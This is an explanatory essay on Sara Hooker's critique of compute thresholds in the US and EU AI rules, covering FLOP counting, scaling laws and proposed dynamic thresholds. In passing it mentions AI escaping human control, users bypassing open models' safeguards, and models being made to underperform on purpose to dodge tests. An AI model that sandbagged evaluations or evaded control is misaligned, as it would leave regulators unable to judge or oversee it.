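# Sara Hooker's critique of compute thresholds and of AI policy led by existential risk

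## Sara Hooker's work and the thresholds she criticises

Sara Hooker is a computer scientist who works on getting more out of machine-learning models with less computing power. Her main contribution to the debate over AI regulation is an essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or policy. A developer who uses more than that number to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as reporting the model to the government. The United States set a threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the European Union set a lower one in its 2024 AI Act. Both thresholds are based on the idea that the models trained with the most computation are the most likely to be dangerous.

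Hooker argues that AI policy focuses too much on speculative dangers, such as AI escaping human control, and too little on harms that existing models already cause. She also wants AI research to be open to more people and to serve more languages. She does not deny future risks, and lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among researchers' concerns. She asks governments to say which future risks justify a threshold.

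### Career and interests

Hooker spent five years as a research scientist at Google, in the Google Brain group. In 2022 she joined Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments, as the first head of its research lab, Cohere For AI, later renamed Cohere Labs. She announced her departure in the summer of 2025 and stayed through September, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. In October, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs* that she had founded Adaption Labs, a San Francisco company, with Sudip Roy, previously Cohere's senior director of inference. The company had raised $50 million by February 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*).

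Hooker wrote the 2024 essay while she worked for Cohere, a model developer, and compute thresholds are rules for model developers. The small models she cites as beating much larger ones include Cohere's Command R 35B and Aya 23 8B.

Her current company, Adaption, gives her a second stake. Kahn calls it a bet against the industry's belief that bigger models trained on more data are the way to more capable AI. One of Adaption's ideas is to leave a trained model's internal settings alone and change its behaviour as it answers, for example by choosing among small add-on models to suit the question. Hooker told Kahn that computation used at that point achieves far more than computation used in training. If she is right, Adaption stands to profit, and a rule that counts only training operations misses a growing share of what makes a model capable.

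Neither interest explains her views fully. The essay's list of strong small models also includes Meta's Llama-3 8B and Google's Gemma 27B, and she was sceptical of scale years before she had a company to fund. Her financial interest matters more when judging her forecasts. When she told Kahn that "most labs won't quadruple the size of their model each year", she was announcing a funding round that depended on investors agreeing with her, so a claim like that needs support from people with no financial stake in it.

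### "The Hardware Lottery"

Hooker had already expressed this scepticism in print in 2020, when she worked for Google, which had no obvious reason to want large models criticised. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her central example is the neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. Researchers had most of the necessary methods early but lacked a suitable machine. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to change each number to reduce the program's errors, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the kind of network that would later dominate image recognition. The general-purpose processors of the time were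 good at carrying out complicated instructions in sequence, and their data had to pass through a single narrow channel to and from memory. Neural networks mostly require matrix multiplication, which consists of huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions that can run side by side. Networks of more than a few layers were therefore impractical to train on those processors.

The solution was the graphics processor (GPU), which chip makers had developed for video games. Drawing moving images also takes many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s a few researchers began using GPUs to train networks. In the Carnegie Council interview *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), Hooker recalls about ten painful years of adapting the chips, mostly by very small research groups. In 2012 GPUs made deep image-recognition networks work, and the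 field switched to them almost at once. Hooker illustrates the effect with two systems that recognised cats. A team at Google trained the first in 2012 on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team did the same job with two such cores and four GPUs.

Before neural networks caught on, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which follow rules that people write down. The programming languages they favoured then, LISP and Prolog, handled logical rules well but neural networks badly. Hooker argues that this was a big part of why the symbolic approach stayed popular for so long.

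If neural networks lost out for decades for reasons that had little to do with their merit, their current dominance is weak evidence that they are the best method possible. Chip makers now design for matrix multiplication, so an idea that needs something else is at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Designing a chip for an unproven idea is a poor bet when, by Hooker's figures, a new generation takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. She also saw diminishing returns from larger models. One image-recognition network had almost twice as many parameters as its predecessor (41.1 million against 21.8 million), but its accuracy rose only from 78.8 to 80 percent.

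This history gives good grounds for not treating today's large-scale methods as final, but it does not show that a better method exists. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and she concludes only that neural networks may not be the only way forward. Evidence in favour of scaling appeared the same year, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as size, data and computation grew, over a very wide range. Developers acted on findings of this kind. Meta's Llama Team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest model took almost 50 times the training computation of the largest Llama 2. The team kept a standard network design and credited its gains mainly to better data and greater scale. The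 approach that won the hardware lottery therefore kept improving for years after Hooker's warning, partly through better data, which is one of her own preferred ways to improve models.

The essay matters for regulation because a legal threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations suits one way of building models. If researchers found a way to reach the same abilities with far fewer operations, the threshold would be too high.

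### Aya

At Cohere, Hooker's best-known project was Aya, an attempt to build a language model for people whom English-centred AI serves badly. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on examples of requests and good answers. Nearly all such examples were in English, so the project began by collecting examples in other languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers used a website to write new examples in their own languages, correct existing ones and rate one another's work.

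The project had 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries, though *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) gives 110 countries for the same group. Hooker has called them researchers, and Kahn calls them computer scientists, but Singh and colleagues explicitly sought anyone fluent in a language, with or without a background in AI. Nearly half used the site on a phone. Asia accounted for 58.8 percent of contributions and Africa for 27.4 percent. Some languages on the original list never drew enough people to be included, while Wolof, a West African language that was not on the list, drew enough.

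The result was the Aya Dataset, with 204,114 examples in 65 languages. The team also published a collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages, made mostly by reformatting and machine-translating existing datasets. Volunteers wrote or corrected about one in 2,500 of those examples by hand, work that money and computing power alone could not easily have replaced.

Üstün and colleagues then built the model, Aya 101. They started from mT5, an existing multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it further on examples in 101 languages, 51 of which have few digital resources. They dropped Wolof because mT5 did not cover it. Aya 101 outperformed mT0 and BLOOMZ, two earlier open multilingual models, on most tasks, while covering twice as many languages. Human judges in seven languages preferred its answers to those of a version of mT0 adapted to the same 101 languages 75 percent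 of the time.

Kahn takes the project to show that careful work on data and training can make up for raw scale. The published comparisons support the narrower claim that Aya 101 was better than earlier open multilingual models, which were not the leading commercial systems of early 2024. Aya 101 was also built on mT5, so it benefited from the computation used to train that model.

Cohere released the Aya 101 model and its dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and sell the work. Later Aya models came with tighter terms. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya-23-35B*, which describes a model for 23 languages, specifies a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Users must also accept the company's acceptable use rules. The same terms apply to Cohere Labs' *Aya Expanse 32B* and to Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters for more than 70 languages,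 which Cohere released after Hooker had left. A research group can download and study all of these models, but a start-up in Lagos or Dhaka could rely on the public licence to build a commercial product only with Aya 101.

### Parameters, training compute and FLOP

The "8B" in a model name such as "Aya 23 8B" means that the model has 8 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed in operations per second.

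Developers seldom need to count the operations one by one, because a simple formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting the operations needed for each token. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

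The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out some operations whose number depends on the length of the text the model reads at once, because these are a small part of the total in large models. They also excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and encode their positions. The later Chinchilla scaling laws count every parameter, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so for them N counts only the parameters in use. With that adjustment, the formula is still standard. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, for example, applies it to a range of open models. The first three rows below come from that paper.

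| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The first three models are the same size, but training the third took 36 times as much compute as training the first. An argument about model size therefore does not necessarily apply to training compute, or vice versa.

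The last row is for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and its figure is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 operations. Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10^25. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need about 1,200 years to perform that many.

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 US threshold was 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the EU figure but well under half the US one to train, so it counted as a special case only in the EU. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach even the EU threshold, almost six times what Qwen3-8B received. When a larger model helps to train a smaller one, the formula does not count the larger model's compute towards the smaller model's total. Meta, for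 example, used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models after their main training runs.

By Hooker's account, no model in use when she wrote had reached the US threshold, and only a handful would have come under the EU rule. She found no justification in either policy for choosing its threshold over a higher or lower one. She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number of FLOP is a poor way to pick out the models that need scrutiny. She concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

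## Whether more training compute means more risk

The case for a compute threshold is that more training compute makes a model better at predicting text, which makes it more capable and so able to do more harm. Hooker thinks this reasoning is too loose to base a law on. She argues that developers have many ways to make a model more capable without much more training compute, and that nobody can work out in advance how many FLOP it takes for a particular danger to appear.

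### Gains that add few training operations

Developers can improve a model by cleaning its data. Hooker points out that removing duplicates and poor text lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens. In her 2025 lecture *The changing space of optimization*, she describes how she and her colleagues trained language models on as little as 30 percent of a dataset and got better results than with all of it.

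Post-training can teach a model to follow instructions, reason step by step or use tools such as a search engine. Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that post-training usually uses about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run. Developers can also use distillation, in which a large model writes training examples for a small one, so that the small model needs less training of its own.

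Other gains come when people use the model, for example by having it produce several answers and keep the best. In her lecture, Hooker cites Command A, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, whose win rate rose by more than 10 percent when it could choose among up to five answers. Users can also paste whole books into some models' prompts. Hooker warns that if somebody pastes in sensitive biological data, the number of training operations may have little to do with the risk. A new network design could also change the relationship between compute and ability altogether, as the move to deep image-recognition networks did in 2012.

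It is easy to overstate how much these methods add. Hooker writes that inference-time methods can improve performance between 5 and 20 times. Heim and Koessler cite the same research as showing that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. That is a much smaller gain, because performance rises very slowly with compute. In the scaling law that Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* examines, accuracy (defined as 1 divided by the model's error) grows with the 1/20th power of compute, so 20 times the compute raises accuracy by only about 16 percent.

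Even on Heim and Koessler's reading, the gains could make a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, as capable as an unimproved model trained with 10^26, the 2023 US threshold. These methods therefore make a fixed threshold go out of date. But developers can apply most of them to their largest models too, so the methods do not by themselves change which models are the most capable.

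### Small models against large ones

Hooker cites the Open LLM Leaderboard as evidence that small models have already caught up with larger ones. The company Hugging Face used this leaderboard to rank downloadable models by their scores on a set of tests. Hooker took the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters on each day, and the average score of these models rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent in about two years. The number of larger models that scored below the best small one also grew over time.

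The doubling shows that a model's size doesn't set a fixed limit on its ability, although the tests were public and developers could tune their models to them. The plot of large models beaten by small ones is weaker evidence, because it compares the best small model with any large one, however old or badly trained. It therefore cannot show that the best small models beat the best large ones. Hooker conceded in her lecture that the largest models ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The top model there with a known size was DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters.

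She also gives individual cases. Meta's Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, the work of an international group of researchers, with 4.5 percent of its parameters. These are comparisons of size, whereas the laws count operations. The 6ND formula (six times parameters times training tokens) gives a different picture:

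| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute. This case supports Hooker, because a regulator who ranked the two models by FLOP would have put the weaker one first. Yet Llama-3 8B took almost twice as much compute as BLOOM, because BLOOM's developers trained a huge model on very little text. Any model with 8 billion parameters takes more training compute than BLOOM if it is trained on more than about 8 trillion tokens. Aya 23 8B therefore beat BLOOM with fewer parameters, but not necessarily with less training compute.

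A model's age also matters. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Llama-3 8B came out seven months after Falcon 180B, so at that rate it should have needed a little over half of Falcon's compute, but it needed only a fifth. However, the plausible range for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, and if the true figure is near two months, age alone would explain all of the gap.

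All three models were also well below both thresholds. Their results show that ranking models by FLOP can put them in the wrong order, but they do not test whether models above 10^25 FLOP are more dangerous than those below it. Ho and colleagues' finding is a more direct problem for the laws. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then two years after a model crosses the EU threshold, developers can match it with an eighth of the compute, and the new model will fall below the threshold.

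### What scaling laws can predict

A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but regulators need to know things like whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Hooker argues that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for errors in text prediction, and that attempts to predict particular abilities often give inconsistent results.

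She also gives statistical reasons for caution. Each data point in a scaling law is a trained model, and training is expensive, so researchers often fit the curve to fewer than 100 points. A company planning its next model has to extend the curve only a short way, but a legislator who wants a threshold to last must extend it across several orders of magnitude, where small errors grow. Hooker mentions one exception, coding ability, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Hacking depends partly on writing code, so some cyber risks may be easier to forecast than her general argument implies.

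Later work supports her on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as models got better at predicting text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, they fell, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or followed no clear pattern. Small changes to an experiment could change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores followed an irregular curve for one research group's models and a regular one for another's. The groups' methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

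The figure of 39 percent is based on only 46 tasks, all from one paper, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The two papers are compatible despite that title, because the 2024 study found that the average score over many tasks was predictable and left individual tasks to future work. Robertson, in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, asks whether different people would sort the curves into "predictable" and "unpredictable" in the same way. Lourie and his co-authors expect that better methods might remove some of the unpredictability. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a careful choice of scoring method reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

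Regulators can therefore estimate a model's general ability fairly well from its training compute, but they cannot reliably predict when it will acquire a particular skill. Hooker is right that nobody has shown why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Her point also weakens a common argument for thresholds, that bigger models will develop new, unforeseeable abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object that no evidence could refute this claim because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

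But unpredictability is not a reason to leave large models alone, because if nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, someone has to test it afterwards. Regulators cannot test every model, so they need an easy way to choose which ones to test.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to select which models to test. They agree with Hooker that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", and they cite her for it. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities. The safeguards then depend on the test results, and compute should play little part after the initial selection. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment.

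They argue that compute suits this job because developers can estimate it before training, while a benchmark score is available only afterwards. Cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's data or model design. It is also hard to cheat, since a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. Using compute also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. They estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million.

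Critics accuse Hooker of lacking nuance about what thresholds are for and of misdescribing the laws that contain them. The criticism is partly fair. Much of her essay argues that compute is a poor measure of risk, and hardly anyone proposes to use it as the only one. But she does say that the laws use thresholds to trigger reporting and scrutiny. Her main worry is that as small models improve, some that deserve an audit will stay under the threshold, which is a problem even if the threshold is only a first filter. Missing such a model is more serious than flagging a harmless one, whose developer would have to do some paperwork and testing.

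Defenders who call the threshold a first filter still need to show that new dangers appear first in the most heavily trained models, so that regulators can learn of them before smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes compute as "strongly correlated with model capabilities". The same group's *AI in 2030* goes further and calls growth in compute the key to AI progress, but that includes inference compute, which the thresholds don't count.

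Hooker's own research gives some support to defenders of compute thresholds. Training reduces a model's average error, so the model learns common patterns early and rare ones late. She finds that extra size mostly improves performance on rare examples. In one of her experiments, removing 90 percent of the parameters from an image-recognition network reduced its performance by only about 3 percent, and the losses were mainly on unusual images. She considers this a very inefficient way to learn a small part of the data. But the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is also rare in ordinary text. If large models are better mainly at learning rare information, they may be the first to acquire that knowledge. Nobody has tested this directly, and Hooker does not draw the inference.

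### "On the Slow Death of Scaling"

In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker repeats the leaderboard evidence and the comparisons with Falcon and BLOOM, and applies them to the future of AI research. She expects progress to come more from inference-time compute, synthetic data that developers can adjust as they go, and better ways for people and models to interact than from extra parameters. In a passage quoted in *Everything Intelligent Adapts* by Mozilla Ventures, an investor in her company, she writes that people who accept that abilities appear unpredictably are admitting that scaling laws "don't actually equip us to know what is coming". Dubach (2026), an investor with no declared stake in her company, writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that she may be right about the technical limits, but that the timing is still very hard to predict.

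Hooker made the argument more precise at a 2026 conference, where she predicted that the leading companies will not make their models another four times larger in pre-training, the main training run, unless someone finds a new architecture (AI Engineer, *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, 2026). An audience member objected that small models often learn from larger ones that are expensive to train. Hooker accepted that the leading models remain large. She expects closer competition among developers already near the top and does not recommend that everyone switch to tiny models.

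Her prediction is about model size. It could come true without much affecting compute thresholds, because companies could keep training models of the same size on more tokens. Outsiders will also find the prediction hard to check, because the leading companies seldom publish the size of their models or the FLOP used to train them.

The available estimates show no sign that companies are running short of computing power. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, put the capacity of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be enough to pre-train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 400 times the EU threshold, though it doesn't show that anyone has trained such a model. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million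 in all of 2023. These totals cannot settle the dispute with Hooker, because they include the cost of serving customers and running experiments, and she too expects companies to spend heavily on inference. But they do make it unlikely that the most capable models will soon come from developers with little computing power.

### Where abilities appear first, and how soon they become cheap

Both sides can cite the results of 2025 and 2026, because those results bear on two separate questions: which models are first to do something new, and how long it takes before models trained with less compute can do it too.

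The first models to reach a new level of capability have come from the richest developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the most capable have always been closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private. This supports the first-filter argument, but only indirectly, because AISI did not measure compute. Closed models are not necessarily trained with more compute than open ones, and some open models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, took a great deal of it.

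Closed models are only a few months ahead of open ones. In July 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, after an earlier estimate of three. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. AISI warned that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

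The price of using models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. By another estimate in the paper, the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about threefold a year on AIME 2024, a high-school competition. Training costs need not fall at the same rate as these costs of use.

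Hooker's strongest evidence from this period concerns models that people can run at home. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general tests. Models that small are likely to fall below the thresholds. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3-8B received, would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold and far below the 2023 US one. An ability that first appeared in a model covered by the law could therefore reach home computers within a year, in a model trained with too little compute to be covered.

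A compute threshold can give regulators some months of warning about a new danger if they test the largest models promptly and act on what they find, but it cannot keep smaller models from later posing the same danger. Hooker's criticism is strongest against a government that expects a fixed threshold to do both. The government would have to lower the threshold as training methods improve to keep covering every model with a given ability, but raise it as computing gets cheaper to keep covering only the newest and most expensive models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and conclude that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down.

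## How the laws count computation, and what Hooker would use instead

The 2023 US executive order required a company to tell the government when it was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company also had to report its measures to protect the model's weights from theft and the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous. The order did not require companies to run these tests, but Heim and Koessler thought the duty to report would push them to do so, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

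The EU AI Act imposes more duties on the developer of a general-purpose model that passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. However, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold because of, for instance, its number of users. The Act can therefore cover the small but dangerous models that worry Hooker, but only if the Commission notices them.

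### What goes into the count

Hooker also complains that neither text properly explained how to count FLOP. A developer close to the threshold could therefore stay under it by counting differently, without making its model any safer.

Hooker wrote that compute thresholds "completely ignored" what a small model gains from a large one's output through distillation. That was fair to the US order but less fair to the EU Act, whose preamble includes the computation developers use to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune a model before release. But Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that neither text made clear whether a small model's total should include any of an earlier model's compute if that earlier model was itself below the threshold.

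Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving in computation of up to tenfold when a developer distills one model from another. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and come under the EU rules. They would also take account of inference, because using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual to answer a question can typically replace about 100 times as much training. That would be hard to enforce, since users often decide how much computation to use on an answer after the model's release. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

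Developers also often publish a model after its main training run, and other companies then train it further. Hooker doubts that anyone can keep a reliable total across all these stages, especially when many participants train a model together on their own machines. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because later training usually adds little compute and different companies may train a single model further hundreds of times. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, later training added about 14 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning once it passes 15 percent of the original training compute. Their rule suits current models better, because developers of reasoning models now use far more compute for later training than was usual in 2024.

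For a mixture-of-experts model, Hooker asks whether the count should cover all the model's parts or only the active ones, and recommends counting everything. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters, about half the EU threshold, and 4.8 × 10^25 for all of them, nearly five times the threshold. But the chips carry out only the lower number of operations. That number already includes the training of every part, because different tokens go to different parts. A law that counts operations therefore counts only the parameters active for each token, even if its text doesn't state this explicitly.

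Compute is harder to count when a company combines several models. If it trains three separately with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, none reaches the EU threshold, but together they took 1.5 × 10^25. The same problem arises when one model passes its output to the next, or when AI agents work together and use outside tools. Both laws use the word "model", which suggests that each one counts separately, but Heim and Koessler agree that regulators need to say where a model ends and a system begins. Adding up the compute of all the models would not solve the problem, because a chain of weak and harmless models might then cross the threshold. The EU Act addresses part of this risk through separate rules for AI systems in areas such as hiring and education, which apply however much compute went into them.

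The two laws also differ on which operations to count. To save memory, developers increasingly store a model's numbers less precisely, sometimes as whole numbers. The US order counted whole-number (integer) and floating-point operations alike. The EU Act mentions only floating-point operations, so Hooker warns that a developer could do part of the training in whole numbers and leave it out of the total. She also objects to the US approach of counting all these operations equally, because less precise ones usually achieve less.

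Heim and Koessler agree that the Act should simply say "operations". They worry less about the remaining details, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a counting error of a factor of two equals six months' growth. This reasoning works well for a regulator who wants a rough list of models to examine, but it is less helpful to a company whose total is 0.9 × 10^25 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by another.

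### Biology and languages

Models for different purposes need very different amounts of compute. The 2023 order allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins. Hooker reports that by July 2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded this threshold sixfold, and many other models were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models posed a clearly different risk from earlier ones, and suggested the threshold was too low.

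The example shows that the 10^23 threshold meant little, because nobody had said what was supposed to change at that level. It doesn't show that xTrimoPGLM was harmless, since Hooker cites no safety tests of it. The wording also let developers avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total. The model would then be subject to the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological.

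Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include these tools would cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters much more for them, and researchers have not established how the tools' abilities grow with compute.

Hooker's point about languages follows from her work on Aya. A model that covers many languages has to divide its capacity among them, so it performs worse in each than a model of the same size that covers only one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Developers can make up for it with a larger model or more training, but both use more FLOP. A single threshold may therefore penalise developers who try to serve speakers of more languages.

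The reasoning is sound, but it affects few developers because few are close to the threshold. By the 6ND formula, a model the size of Aya-23-35B would need about 48 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, a third more than Qwen3-8B was trained on. The penalty would fall on companies that build very large multilingual models. Hooker does not estimate how much compute each extra language takes.

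### A moving cut-off

Hooker accepts fixed limits for quantities that hardly change from year to year, such as birth weight or drivers' blood alcohol. Training compute changes quickly, and a few models use far more of it than the rest. She would therefore replace the fixed threshold with a dynamic one that changes with the models released, and would use a risk index instead of FLOP alone.

The index would combine several measures. A government worried about biological weapons would include tests of dangerous biological knowledge. It could also add a general measure, such as how people rate a model's answers, and keep FLOP as one component once regulators had agreed how to count it. Each year the models in the top 5 to 10 percent would receive extra scrutiny. Regulators could rank specialised models, such as biological ones, separately from general-purpose ones. Hooker does not say which tests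 to use or how much weight each should have.

Hooker bases her percentile threshold on the EU's definition of the risk of poverty, an income below 60 percent of the median. That cut-off rises with incomes, so nobody has to amend the law. She argues that a percentile would also apply to models already in use and give new safety institutes a steady amount of work so they can build expertise.

But a percentile threshold sets a quota, and the number of dangerous models need not match it. Suppose developers release 400 models in a year and regulators examine the top 10 percent, or 40. If 60 of the models are dangerous, at least 20 go unexamined, even if the index ranks every model perfectly. If none are dangerous, regulators still examine 40. If developers release another 200 trivial models, the quota rises to 60, although the risk has not changed.

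The EU poverty line avoids this defect because it doesn't fix in advance how many people fall below it. A closer equivalent would cover every model scoring above some multiple of the median. The number of models covered could then rise or fall, though many trivial releases would still lower the median and bring in more models.

Timing is a bigger problem, because test scores, unlike planned FLOP, come only after training. Under an index based on tests, a company would not know during training whether the law required it to guard the weights against theft. If the cut-off were a percentile, the company's status would also depend on what its competitors released that year. Regulators could apply the previous year's cut-off, but the company would still have to guess its own score. Heim and Koessler also warn that developers could lower a model's score by choosing favourable tests or deliberately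 making it underperform.

Hooker's index would therefore work better alongside the compute threshold than in place of it. Regulators could use the threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and then apply the index to the models above it. They would still need another way to find dangerous models trained with little compute.

A fixed threshold has its own serious weakness, because it covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast the number would grow. They projected the total computing power available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would be used to train released models, and divided that share between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

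| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The forecast for 2028 ranges from 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold. It probably undercounts the total, because it relies on a database of notable models. But some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, so the EU rules will not apply to them.

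The last column describes another dynamic threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far. It would keep the regulator's work roughly constant, as Hooker wants, and a developer could still tell before training whether its model was likely to be covered. But it relies on FLOP alone, and a model could drop out of scope merely because someone had trained a larger one. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders. The same question applies to Hooker's percentile, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after 40 better models have appeared.

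### What lawmakers did next

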